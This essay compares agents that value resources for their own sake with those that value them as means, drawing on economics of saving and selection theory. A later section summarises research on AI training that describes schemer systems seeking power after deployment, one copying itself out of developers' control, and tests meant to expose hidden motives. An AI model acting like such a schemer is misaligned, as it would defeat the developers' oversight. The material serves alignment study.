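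A donor can also postpone spending forever while always having a definite date in mind. In the essay's example, a donor cares only about people alive at the time of the decision. Suppose the money doubles every 50 years, 1% of the people alive today die each year, and the good the money does is proportional to how many of them remain. The best date to spend it is then about 28 years away. But when that date arrives, the donor cares about everyone alive then, including those born since, so the same calculation gives a date another 28 years away.

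Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a puzzle related to Pollock's. God offers Donald Trump, who has just arrived in Purgatory, two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. He accepts, but at the end of his day in Hell God offers him the same deal again, with the days in Heaven still to come. He accepts every time and so spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the idea that each decision could be rational while the whole pattern is irrational. They blame the outcome on his inability to bind himself to a plan, and conclude that such cases don't count against standard decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this defense has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it.

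Whoever is right, directors who never dig are as much of an obstacle as managers who love money to anyone else who needs it. Offering the directors wells for units also stops working if they keep planning to dig later. They will refuse every offer, because a unit would eventually pay for more wells than any driller could promise. But if they realize that they will never dig, they should accept even one well for the whole fund.

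The motives still differ in what would change them. The pipeline would still take away the directors' reason to accumulate, and they would still dig if a confiscation were announced for next year.

An observer could also offer both endowments a deed that obliges their trustees to spend everything on wells in some future year, and let them choose the year. Directors who understand their problem should sign. If they choose year 200, they will get about 1.7 million wells. Year 201 would give them 5% more, but without the deed they might keep postponing and get none. The managers would refuse unless they cared only about the years before the chosen date or expected to get out of the deed. Signing spends none of the fund, so the observer could learn the directors' motive two centuries before they dig.

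## Evidence from the saving of wealthy households

Economists have long studied how rich people save to work out what they want their money for. The usual starting point is the life-cycle model, in which people save while they work, spend the money in retirement and would ideally die with nothing left. Rich households save much more than this model predicts, and many spend little of their wealth in old age. They may value wealth for its own sake, want to leave it to someone, or worry about the cost of medical care.

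### How much more the rich save

The economist Milton Friedman pointed out in 1957 that people save more in unusually good years, so saving rates would rise with this year's income even if everyone saved the same share of their lifetime earnings. In *Do the Rich Save More?*, Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004) therefore ranked American households by signs of lasting income, such as education, consumption and earnings in other years, as well as by current income. The table gives median saving rates for households headed by someone in their forties, and counts any growth in wealth between 1983 and 1989 as saving.

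| Income group | Ranked by average income | Ranked by income six years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1% | 2% |
| Middle fifth | 11% | 11% |
| Highest fifth | 24% | 25% |
| Top 5% | 37% | 40% |
| Top 1% | 51% | 46% |

The figures for the top two groups could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, found a similar pattern in 2022 data. They compared the wealth, including pensions and Social Security, of households aged 48 to 62 with their lifetime earnings. Wealth was between 20% and 30% of lifetime earnings throughout the bottom 60% of earners, 45% in the ninth decile and 101% in the top 2%.

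Rising asset prices explain part of this. An owner who leaves appreciated shares alone gets richer without deciding to save, and may be as inattentive as many participants in the overearning experiments. In Norway, Fagereng and colleagues found that richer families saved a larger share of their income only if capital gains counted as saving. But when Llanes and colleagues removed unrealized gains from their American data, the top 2% still had 71% of their lifetime earnings, compared with 36% in the ninth decile. The studies also rank people differently, with the Norwegian one ranking them mainly by wealth, which puts many retired people who have finished saving near the top.

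Households could save in this pattern without valuing wealth for itself. Dynan and colleagues simulated households with different motives to see which could produce it. If high-income households were just more patient, they would save more when young but also run down their wealth faster when old, and in the data they run down little of it. The simulation came closer to the data when it included a wish to leave money to children, uncertain income and medical costs, and a public safety net for people with few assets. In that version, high-income households saved 18.3% of their income when young and drew down only 1.8% when old, while low-income households saved nothing at either age.

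### Wealth in the utility function

Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argued that neither the life-cycle model nor concern for heirs can explain the very richest households. Even simulated households that cared as much about the distant future as about the present accumulated far less than the top 1% actually do. Carroll's alternative gives kept wealth a value of its own. A person with lifetime wealth w spends c, keeps k = w − c, and chooses c to maximize

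c^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) + (k + γ)^(1−α)/(1−α).

The first term is the value of spending and the second is the value of wealth. ρ and α determine how quickly spending and wealth, respectively, lose their appeal as the person gets more of them. If ρ is greater than α, spending loses its appeal faster. A positive γ limits the appeal of even the first unit of kept wealth, so people with little money keep none.

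In Carroll's example ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, which makes the total −1/c + ln(k + 1). An extra unit of spending then adds 1/c², and an extra unit of kept wealth adds 1/(k + 1). At the best choice these are equal, so

k = c² − 1.

Someone who doubles their spending from 5 to 10 units therefore keeps 99 units instead of 24.

| Lifetime wealth | Spent | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
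| 5 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 73% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The share approaches 100% as wealth grows, although everyone in the table has the same tastes. Even a mild fondness for owning things is enough to produce this pattern, as long as it fades more slowly than the pleasure of spending. Carroll notes that if Bill Gates's wealth, then about $40 billion, earned 10% a year, he would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last to stop getting richer.

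With k as an estate, the same formula also describes someone who enjoys the thought of leaving money to others, and economists who study bequests use functions of the same form. Carroll acknowledges this and adds that people who want power, a large charitable foundation or a high score in the game of business would save in nearly the same way. A good fit is therefore weak evidence about whether the rich are terminal accumulators.

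Some people want wealth for the social standing it brings, a desire that Bakshi and Chen (1996), in *The Spirit of Capitalism and Stock-Market Prices*, call "the spirit of capitalism," after the sociologist Max Weber. These people value wealth as a means but never have to spend it, so an observer cannot identify them by waiting for them to do so. Their reactions to other people's fortunes might identify them, since in Bakshi and Chen's model their saving and risk-taking depend on the standards of those around them. Their caution alone would reveal little, because a stronger capitalist spirit can make investors either more or less averse to risk, as Smith (2001) showed in *How Does the Spirit of Capitalism Affect Stock Market Prices?*

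### Heirs, gifts and annuities

To separate a love of wealth from a bequest motive, an observer has to look beyond how much people save, and could compare rich people with and without children. Carroll found that 23% of wealthy elderly people with children said they had spent more than their income in the past year, but essentially none of those without children did. Among people who died in 1982 and owed estate tax, those without children had been about as rich as those with children. If parents had been saving mainly for their children, the childless would probably have had less.

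This evidence is suggestive, but the surveys included few wealthy childless people, and some of the parents' spending may have been gifts to their children. Childless people may also want to leave money to charity, or may save more for their own care because they have no children to look after them.

Another possible test is whether wealthy people buy annuities, which turn a lump sum into an income that stops at death. Suppose a retiree with 100 units will certainly live for one more decade and has a 50% chance of living for a second. Ignoring interest, the retiree can safely spend 50 units per decade alone, while an insurer that breaks even can pay 100/1.5 ≈ 67. Someone who wants money only for their own spending should therefore buy the annuity. Carroll estimated that the average household over 65 held 55% of its wealth in annuities and similar forms, including Social Security and its home,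 while the richest 1% held only 10% of their wealth in these forms. So the richest don't seem to be saving just for a long retirement. However, people may also refuse an annuity because they love wealth, want to leave it to their children, or may need a large sum for medical treatment.

Gifts are more revealing. Kaplow (2009), in *Utility from Accumulation*, used a model of people who enjoy holding wealth to study when they give it away. Suppose a widow has money that she will never need, and her children will lose 40% of it to tax if they inherit it but nothing if she gives it to them now. If she cares only about her children, she gives it now. If she also enjoys holding it, and a year of holding a unit is worth as much to her as 0.05 units in her children's hands, waiting a year gains her 0.05 and risks losing 0.4. She waits if her chance of dying that year is below

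0.05/0.4 = 12.5%.

Research by McGarry and Poterba suggests that many wealthy households pass up the tax savings from giving early. But an observer still has to rule out caution as the reason for waiting, since a parent who gives money away can't count on getting it back.

### The fear of medical costs

Most of older Americans' spending on long-term care comes late in life, and it can use up a family's savings. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save?*, estimated how much of retired single people's saving such spending could explain. In their model, average yearly out-of-pocket medical costs rise from $1,100 at age 75 to $9,200 at age 95. For a 95-year-old in the top fifth by lifetime income, they average $15,800.

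Between the ages of 74 and 84, median wealth in this top fifth fell from $170,000 to $130,000, both in the data and in the model. When the researchers removed medical costs from the model, median wealth fell to $60,000. Medical costs had large effects even in a version where retirees could choose how much care to buy.

De Nardi and colleagues also found a bias that makes old people look thriftier than they are. Richer people live longer, so the average wealth of survivors can hold steady even while each of them is running down their wealth. Ignoring this would hide more than half of the decline in wealth among the 74-year-olds in their sample. Carroll's evidence that the top 1% don't run down their wealth comes from comparing people of different ages, so it may have the same bias.

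The study's top fifth was not rich by Carroll's standards, since its median wealth never exceeded $200,000. Removing the bequest motive from the model hardly changed saving for most of the sample, but De Nardi and colleagues say they had too few very rich people to measure that motive well. *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?*, a later paper by De Nardi, French and colleagues, found that medical costs matter most for middle-income single people, and that bequests matter most for couples and high-income single people.

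### Asking people to choose

It is hard to tell from saving data whether people save out of caution or to leave bequests, because the same dollar can serve both purposes. It pays for care if its owner needs care, and otherwise goes to the heirs. *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a 65-year-old woman who has $80,000 and spends $12,000 of her $25,000 yearly income. She might be saving because she badly wants to leave a bequest, even if she wouldn't mind relying on Medicaid, the public program that pays for care when people have almost nothing left. She might instead be saving because she dreads Medicaid, even if she cares little about her heirs.

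The researchers therefore wrote "strategic survey questions", hypothetical choices designed to separate motives that are hard to tell apart in ordinary behavior. They asked 938 mostly retired people to imagine winning $100,000 and dividing it between two locked boxes. Money in one box could pay only for private long-term care, and money in the other would go only to their heirs, so no dollar could serve both purposes.

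People without children put 68.5% of the prize into the care box on average, and parents put in 51.5%. This weakens Carroll's comparison of the two groups, because they may save similar amounts for different reasons. In a second question, respondents imagined having $200,000, one year to live and a need for care. About 83% would pay $50,000 for private care instead of using Medicaid and leaving the whole sum to their heirs.

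For each of 268 single people, Ameriks and colleagues then estimated the strengths of the two motives that best fitted both the person's spending and their answers. Spending alone was consistent with a bequest motive close to zero for more than 90% of them. Once the answers were included, over a quarter seemed to have a strong bequest motive. Like choices made in a second environment, the answers ruled out combinations of motives that spending alone had allowed.

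Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, put more detailed questions to 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard, whose median financial wealth was about $528,000. In one, respondents imagined that they had a year to live and needed help with daily activities throughout, and they divided $100,000 between their own spending and a bequest. They could not pass on anything left from their own share, so money kept out of caution could not become an accidental bequest. The estimates imply that people value an extra dollar more when they need care than as a bequest, however much they already have for either. Yet the care and bequest motives contribute about equally to saving late in life, presumably in part because some people die without ever needing long-term care.

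People may not do what they say they would do, although the researchers tested whether respondents understood the scenarios, and most did. A more serious limitation is that neither study's model allows for people who value wealth for itself. The 2007 model attributes a very wealthy person's low spending entirely to a bequest motive, because such a person is in no danger of needing Medicaid. It would attribute a miser's equally low spending to the same motive. The questions help separate two instrumental motives, but they don't measure how many people have a terminal one.

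### After a terminal diagnosis

Real events can be more informative about why people hold wealth. The widow in the earlier example waits to give her money away while her chance of dying each year is below 12.5%. If her doctor tells her she probably has only months to live, she should give it away at once. A parent who cared only about the children's inheritance would have given the money away long before.

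Kopczuk (2007), in *Bequest and Tax Planning*, studied wealthy Americans whose estates were subject to tax. Compared with people who died instantly, those who had been terminally ill for months or years had estates 15 to 20% smaller on their tax returns, and those who had been ill for days or weeks had estates about 5 to 10% smaller. According to the NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2006), medical bills and lost wages are unlikely to explain the gap. Kopczuk found signs that people rushed to plan their estates after falling ill, and concluded that the rich care what happens to their estates but care more about holding on to their wealth while they live.

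This is the best evidence here that people value holding wealth, because the illness changes how long they can expect to hold it without changing who their heirs are. But it has other possible explanations. Some people may have put off a task that made them think about death. Others may have kept a reserve in case they lived to 100, and a diagnosis removes that worry even if the illness costs little. Owners may also want control of a company or influence over their children, which they lose by giving early. The railroad magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, whom Carroll quotes, said that if you give away the surplus, "you give away the control." Estate planning can also reduce the value a family reports to the tax authorities by more than it reduces the wealth the dying person holds.

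Dutch researchers repeated the comparison using records of every death in the Netherlands between 2006 and 2013. According to *Giving with a warm hand*, people who died after an illness left less than people who died suddenly, and single people who died of cancer left about 24% less financial wealth. But in another version of the analysis, Suari-Andreu found a significant effect only for married men, especially the richest. Both versions suggest that people plan before death, but they differ on which people do, so the Dutch evidence is harder to rely on.

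A strategic survey question could test some of the explanations that a diagnosis leaves open. Suppose respondents had to divide $100,000 among three accounts. The first would pay only for their care, and the second would go to their heirs. The third would stay in their name and earn interest for life, but they could never spend it, lend it or give it away, and it would vanish when they died. Cautious people would have a reason to use the first account, and people who want to leave a bequest would have a reason to use the second. The third would attract people who like having wealth, but not people who want control, because they could do nothing with the money. People who want status would choose it only if others could see the balance, so researchers could repeat the question with a third account that nobody else knew about. Some misers might be too embarrassed to choose the third account,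 and others might realize that they had only enjoyed having money they could spend.

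## The argument that selection cannot tell the two apart

Even if no observer can tell terminal and instrumental accumulators apart, competition would still favor one kind if that kind gathered resources faster or lost them less often. Selection here means any process in which types that grow faster or survive longer come to make up more of the total, whether that total is a population of animals, the money in a market or the stars that civilizations have settled.

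One argument holds that selection cannot favor either kind. It has three premises:

1. Selection changes how common a type is only through how fast it grows and how well it survives.
2. An agent's growth and survival depend on what it does, not on why it does it.
3. Until competition is over, a competent instrumental accumulator does whatever a terminal accumulator would do.

If all three are true, selection favors neither kind while competition lasts.

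The first premise is close to a definition. The second holds as long as others respond only to an agent's conduct and can't see its motives. Most of the dispute is about the third.

One reason to accept the premise is that resources help with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats resources, information and survival as forms of power, which agents can want whatever their other goals are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that seeking power can be the best policy under a criterion that gives power no value of its own. But the premise requires both kinds of agent to gather resources equally well, and having a reason to gather them doesn't guarantee that. Two endowments may both be managed to make money, but if one earns 5% and the other 6%, the second will eventually hold nearly all of their combined money.

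The premise also depends on when competition ends. Once the well foundation has dug its wells in year 50, the growth fund holds all the remaining money. The foundation's directors don't mind this unless somebody can use that money to take the wells away. In that case, competition wasn't over, and competent directors would have kept their fund for longer.

### Christiano's condition

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in 2013. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. The first would be foolish to start making people happy while the second expanded unchecked. It should gather resources just as eagerly, or join with others to stop its rival, and make people happy later.

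Christiano's condition was that the agents be fully consequentialist, meaning they choose their actions by working back from the outcomes they want. If they are, selection should not favor any of their values over the others.

Christiano thinks animals and human organizations have mostly not met this condition. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so evolution gave them drives to eat, multiply and hold territory. Organizations that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those that want growth only as a means find it hard to expand without compromising their values. People also can't copy their values exactly. Children form their own, and a foundation slowly takes on the values of the people it can hire. Christiano accepts that wanting growth for its own sake has been an advantage so far, but expects this to change if people build machines that plan well and pass on their values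 accurately.

Selection does favor patience, according to Christiano, because investors who can wait earn more and eventually own much of the wealth, whatever they want it for.

Selection for patience could still change how common each motive is. Suppose there are 100 well foundations and 100 growth funds of equal size, and the directors of 60 foundations are so impatient that they immediately spend all their money on digging wells. The growth funds' share of the remaining money rises from 50% to 100/140 ≈ 71%, even though the patient foundations have grown just as fast as the growth funds. If the growth funds' managers were impatient equally often, and their funds lost as much money as a result, the shares would stay the same. So selection for patience favors agents that value resources for themselves only if they are more patient on average.

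Christiano later gave the third premise a more general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system whose goals conflict with people's could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is much like a stock, because its holder can decide later how to use it.

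Christiano granted that AI systems might gain a one-time advantage by caring more about the distant future than people do, but thought this would not change the basic dynamics. The researcher Wei Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could make people lose much of what they would want on reflection. Dai also pointed out that equal influence may not lead to equally good results if some opportunities disappear while people are still gaining influence.

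### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012, Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to two imaginary civilizations that start settling the stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy lives only after reaching the most distant galaxies within range.

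The Eudaimonians would have to carry their goal with them, but it would add very little weight. A self-copying probe needs propulsion, factories and an enormous store of data on navigation and technology. Shulman supposed that instructions to create happy lives later might add one part in a billion to the data. Since the rest of the probe could be far heavier than its data storage, the instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light.

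These figures are illustrative guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. If the instructions slowed the probes a million times as much, the Eudaimonians would be 10,000 light-years behind, which is still less than the width of our galaxy.

The argument works only if the race ends. In a universe with endless resources in every direction, even a tiny difference in speed would be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could surround their rivals. But the universe is expanding, so probes can reach only galaxies within some billions of light-years.

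The probes must also keep their goal for the whole journey. Shulman noted that computers can compare redundant copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes lasting changes far rarer than mutations in living things. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that a civilization could compete first and use its resources later, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

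### How long selection takes

A selection coefficient, s, is the proportional advantage in growth per generation of one type over another. If p is the advantaged type's share of the total and q is the other type's share, then after t generations

pₜ/qₜ = (p₀/q₀) × (1 + s)ᵗ.

*Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* uses this formula to measure competition between two strains of bacteria in fruit-fly cells. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* instead defines s as the difference between two types' continuous growth rates, which gives almost the same result when the advantage is small.

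A type that starts at 1% has a ratio of 1 to 99. That ratio must grow 99-fold for the type to reach 50%, which takes ln 99 / ln(1 + s) generations. Going from 50% to 99% takes just as long.

| Selection coefficient | Generations from 1% to 50% | Generations from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 96 |
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| One in a trillion | 4.6 trillion | 9.2 trillion |

For endowments that earn 6% and 5% a year, s is 1.06/1.05 − 1 ≈ 0.95%. If the endowments earning 6% start with 1% of the money, they will hold half of it after about 485 years.

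Shulman's civilizations would not have nearly enough time. Suppose the Locusts' advantage is one part in a trillion per generation, and a generation is one journey between stars 10 light-years apart. A probe can make a billion such journeys in 10 billion light-years. If the Locusts started with 1% of the settled stars, they would end with about 1.001%.

### When chance decides

Even if selection favors neither kind of accumulator, one of them may still disappear by chance. Suppose there are always 100 endowments. Each year, one picked at random closes, and a copy of another, also picked at random, replaces it. The number of growth funds then goes up and down until either all of the endowments are growth funds or none are, a process biologists call neutral drift.

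The chance that a type takes over through drift alone equals its initial share. Eventually every endowment will descend from one of the original 100, and each has the same chance of being that one. A single growth fund among 99 well foundations therefore has a 1% chance of being the ancestor of all later endowments. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* notes that, in a population of N, this chance is 1/N for a single newcomer. So if every surviving endowment were a growth fund, that alone would not show that selection had favored growth funds.

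Drift can also hide a real advantage. The table gives results for a population of 10,000 under a standard model that Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. At each step, one member reproduces and one dies, and members of the better type are slightly more likely to reproduce.

| Selection coefficient | Chance that a single newcomer takes over | Compared with no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100% | 1 |
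| 0.001% | 0.0105% | 1.05 times |
| 0.01% | 0.016% | 1.6 times |
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 10 times |

An advantage starts to matter at around 1/N, where N is the effective population size, which is usually much smaller than the number of individuals. Genetic variants with smaller advantages or disadvantages behave as if they were neutral (Palazzo and Gregory 2014, *The Case for Junk DNA*). For humans, N has historically been about 10,000, which puts the threshold at around 0.01%.

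Biologists developed this theory to explain why living things vary so much at the molecular level. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, Motoo Kimura proposed that most of these variants are functionally equivalent, so selection can't distinguish them. The third premise makes a similar claim about motives.

In a small population, drift would swamp the Locusts' advantage of one part in a trillion. But a universe with far more than a trillion settled stars might have an effective population large enough for selection to act on that advantage. The Eudaimonians would then depend on the race ending before selection had much effect.

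### Values that suit expansion

Buhler (2023) argues in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* that, all else equal, we should expect values that make expansion easier to be more common among the civilizations and AI systems that control the most resources. For example, agents that enjoy spreading will probably settle more of space than agents that hate causing "space pollution".

Buhler argues that selection should be much stronger within a civilization than between civilizations, because there is more variety to select from, unless the civilization locks in its values early. Selection within a civilization could also speed up once advanced AI arrives. Hanson made a similar prediction in 1998, that settlers at the front of a wave of colonization, far from its origin, should mainly value whatever keeps them at the front.

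Buhler considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is. The main reason for doubt is that agents with other values can colonize space first and pursue those values later, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do. Buhler calls this the "convergent preemptive colonization argument".

This works for goals that can wait, but not for objections to the expansion itself. Agents that hate space pollution can't put off avoiding it until after they expand, so they will grow more slowly if every fast method pollutes. One of Buhler's readers compared the most advanced technology to a mountain summit. If many paths lead there, agents can avoid the ones they object to, but if there is only one, those who refuse to take it will fall behind.

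An agent can have such scruples whether it values resources as an end or as a means. The growth fund's managers might refuse to invest in polluting companies, while the well foundation's directors might have no objection. If the managers then earned 4% and the directors 5%, selection would favor the directors, who accumulate instrumentally. Buhler's thesis can therefore be true even if selection never favors wanting resources for their own sake.

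Other readers questioned how strong the effect was. One thought that selection between civilizations was extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak, because strong selection needs many different agents competing for a long time, with the winners gaining influence. This reader thought the people trying to control advanced AI seemed more expansionist than average, but not drastically so.

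Buhler replied that the real race into space has not begun. In Buhler's example, "pure grabbers" compete with "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if it is safe. If the two groups race separately, the pure grabbers should win. If the safe grabbers join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer, they slow it down, so they gradually lose their place in it unless they stop insisting on safety.

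Another reader pointed out that physics could limit the advantage. If even slightly expansionist civilizations can travel at almost the speed of light, more eager ones can't go much faster. For example, 99.9% of the speed of light is only 0.9% faster than 99%.

### Rival groups with different growth rates

Christiano used the claim that selection favors patience to argue that the future will probably be good, since patient people would have the most influence over it and most of them have reasonable values. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests this with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. If x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which it spreads and f̄ is the average rate for the whole population, the share changes at the rate

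x(f − f̄).

A group's share of the population grows whenever the group spreads faster than average. If some people care about the distant future and the rest don't, and those who care always spread faster, their share approaches 100%.

Crawford then adds fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. In Crawford's example, people with good long-term values start at 1% and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The equation gives these shares:

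| Time | Good long-term values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.5 | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |

The good group does well only while most people are short-sighted. Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep the highest rate forever, and shows that the length of a lead matters. In another example, the good group spreads steadily at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. One of them is always spreading faster than the good group, but each averages only 0.92, so the good group spreads more over time.

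The model is consistent with the three premises. The replicator equation contains only shares and rates, not motives, so two groups that spread at the same rate keep the same ratio. Christiano's argument implies that equally patient and competent agents should spread at equal rates, while Crawford assumes that they don't, so their disagreement is about real people and institutions.

Crawford gives some reasons to expect different rates. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear, and fanatics are more willing to seize power ruthlessly. Thoughtful people who care about the future may hesitate to act radically, because they worry about the consequences and doubt their own values. Crawford also rejects the claim that selection reliably favors patience, because people with short-term aims can unintentionally reshape institutions for a long time. These are serious objections to Christiano's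 optimism, but they bear on the two kinds of accumulator only if one kind tends to be more cautious or more ruthless than the other.

### Motives that earn the same training score

AI training is a present-day case of selection among motives. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) model an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that led to successful actions and weakens others. A pattern's influence is how much it affects the system's actions, and the patterns that matter most are those that still have influence once the system is deployed.

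Influence is comparable to an endowment's stock. Suppose developers train a coding system with rewards for passing tests. Three quite different kinds of motive could lead it to earn the highest possible score:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, influence or something closely tied to them as an end.
- A schemer wants influence as a means to some long-term goal. The standard example is a system that wants as many paperclips as possible, and so wants to earn a high score, reach deployment and gain power there.
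- A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives and habits that together produce the rewarded behavior, such as wanting to pass tests in one context and to please a grader in another.

A fitness-seeker that wants influence for its own sake resembles the growth fund's managers, and a schemer resembles the well foundation's directors. A third kind of agent, the kludge, has a bundle of different motivations. If all three take the same actions during training, they earn the same score, so selecting on score can't favor any of them. They may still behave very differently in deployment. Schemers will probably seek long-term power, while fitness-seekers may keep doing whatever earns approval. A kludge's behavior depends on which motivations it has.

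Mallen and Shlegeris compare training to Bayesian inference, in which the evidence from scores adjusts the initial probability of each motive. Suppose we initially think a system has a 20% chance of becoming a fitness-seeker, a 30% chance of becoming a schemer and a 50% chance of becoming a kludge. If all three are equally likely to earn the score we observe, these probabilities stay the same. If a kludge is only half as likely as the others to earn it, they become 27%, 40% and 33%. A kludge could be less likely to earn it if training kept presenting new kinds of task, since it may not contain the right habit for each one.

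When scores don't decide, several other considerations could:

- **Number of goals:** Many long-term goals would lead a system to seek influence as a means, which favors schemers over fitness-seekers.
- **Speed:** A schemer has to work out why influence helps its goal, whereas a fitness-seeker can skip that step. Habits may be faster still.
- **Simplicity:** One general motive may take up less of the network than many separate drives, which favors fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges.
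- **Earlier training:** Systems first learn to imitate human text, and some rewarded behavior never develops because they never try it.
- **Disuse:** A schemer that never has to do anything in training except earn reward may gradually lose its original goal and come to want reward for itself.

The last possibility resembles Mill's account of how people come to love money. If it is common, training could produce agents that value resources for their own sake, even though they score no better than agents that value them as means.

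These considerations favor different motives, and nobody knows how much weight each deserves. The three kinds may not score equally well in practice. A schemer might give up some influence to advance its goal another way, for example by copying itself out of the developers' control.

Developers also select systems after training, by testing them and choosing which to deploy. In one proposed test, developers credibly offer a system a high reward for harmful behavior. A system that wants reward should accept, revealing a motive that developers can then try to remove. A schemer, which wants influence as a means, and a system that wants influence as an end should both refuse, because accepting would put their deployment at risk. The test can therefore catch reward-seekers, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two.

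A May 2026 clarification of the model acknowledges that it leaves out AI systems' own reflection on what they want, which may turn out to be the main cause of their motives. It also predicts that culture will shape these motives, as it has shaped human ones, once systems are stable enough to influence one another over long periods. Systems that remember more and communicate better could then change their goals during deployment, when the training scores that selected them no longer matter.

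## How selection could still act on the difference

Selection favors neither kind of accumulator if both gather resources equally well, pass on their motives equally reliably, wait equally long and get the same treatment from others. Real agents may differ in any of these four ways, and selection could then act on their motives.

### Tastes that make up for ignorance

An agent that values resources only as means has to understand what they are good for. Evolution rewards only successful descendants, but people also want food and sex for their own sake. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) explain that people want them this way because they poorly understand how such things lead to descendants.

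In their model, an agent decides whether to take an opportunity, such as some food that is risky to get. It succeeds, meaning that it lives to reproduce, with probability p if it takes the food and q if it doesn't. The agent gets a noisy signal of each probability and has to interpret both signals by the same rule, even if one is less reliable. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and evolution can also give eating a value of its own, y. The agent takes the food if

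y + estimate of p − estimate of q > 0.

If the agent interprets its signals correctly, the best value of y is zero, because a taste for food would only distort its choices. If it misinterprets them, the best y corrects the error in close cases, where a small difference in value changes the decision.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal of q is a random number between 0 and 1. Without a taste for food, the agent succeeds 50% of the time, which is no better than always eating. The best taste is y = 1/3, which raises its success rate to 52.5%. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time, so the taste makes up for almost half of the loss from not knowing q.

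Evolution works through tastes because they are easy to adjust. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favor the ones whose choices help them survive and reproduce. Evolving a brain that innately knows about vitamin A would take far more trial and error.

A fondness for money could help the well foundation in the same way. Suppose its directors believe they have a 6% chance of losing the fund each year, when there is actually no risk. Waiting a year seems to turn one well into 1.05 × 0.94 ≈ 0.987 wells, so they dig immediately and drop out of the competition. If they also valued holding a unit for a year at 0.02 wells, waiting would seem to be worth 1.007 wells, and they would keep accumulating. Directors who knew there was no risk would wait anyway, so the fondness would give them no advantage.

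Tastes may also help agents learn. Samuelson and Swinkels cite Robson's 2001 argument that an animal learning only from its number of descendants would have too few results to learn from, while one that enjoys certain foods gets useful feedback much sooner. Similarly, the growth fund's managers find out every year whether their investments are working. But the directors can read the accounts too, so they are at a disadvantage only if they don't see a growing fund as progress toward wells.

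An evolved taste might also produce distinctive behavior. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution should often make people feel worse about passing up something tempting when it is right in front of them. For example, someone who never thinks of fetching cashews from the pantry may be unable to ignore a bowl of them on the table. An agent following a plan would care about the effort of fetching the cashews, but not about whether it could see them.

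### What it costs to think ahead

Planning can put an agent at a disadvantage even when the agent reaches the right answer, because planning uses time and energy. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton compare agents that always take a fixed action with agents that calculate the best response to each opponent. They study altruism and spite, so their results apply to resource accumulation only by analogy.

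They prove that in a single game, any penalty for reasoning, however small, makes a fixed action the only evolutionarily stable strategy (one that rare newcomers can't displace). With several games, an agent that relies on fixed actions may need a different one for each game, while a reasoning agent can use the same preferences in all of them. In one set of simulations with two games, the penalty was 0.00001 for reasoning and 0.001 for each separate action or preference. The total was therefore 0.002 for two fixed actions and 0.00101 for reasoning from one preference. The reasoning agents usually took over, but a single fixed action won when the two games were nearly identical.

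"Reinvest everything" is a fixed action of this kind. In a steady world, an agent can follow it without wanting anything, and because thinking takes effort, selection favors habit over both kinds of accumulator. In a changing world, the growth fund's managers also have to compare investments and respond to threats. They skip only the final step of asking how the money will serve another goal.

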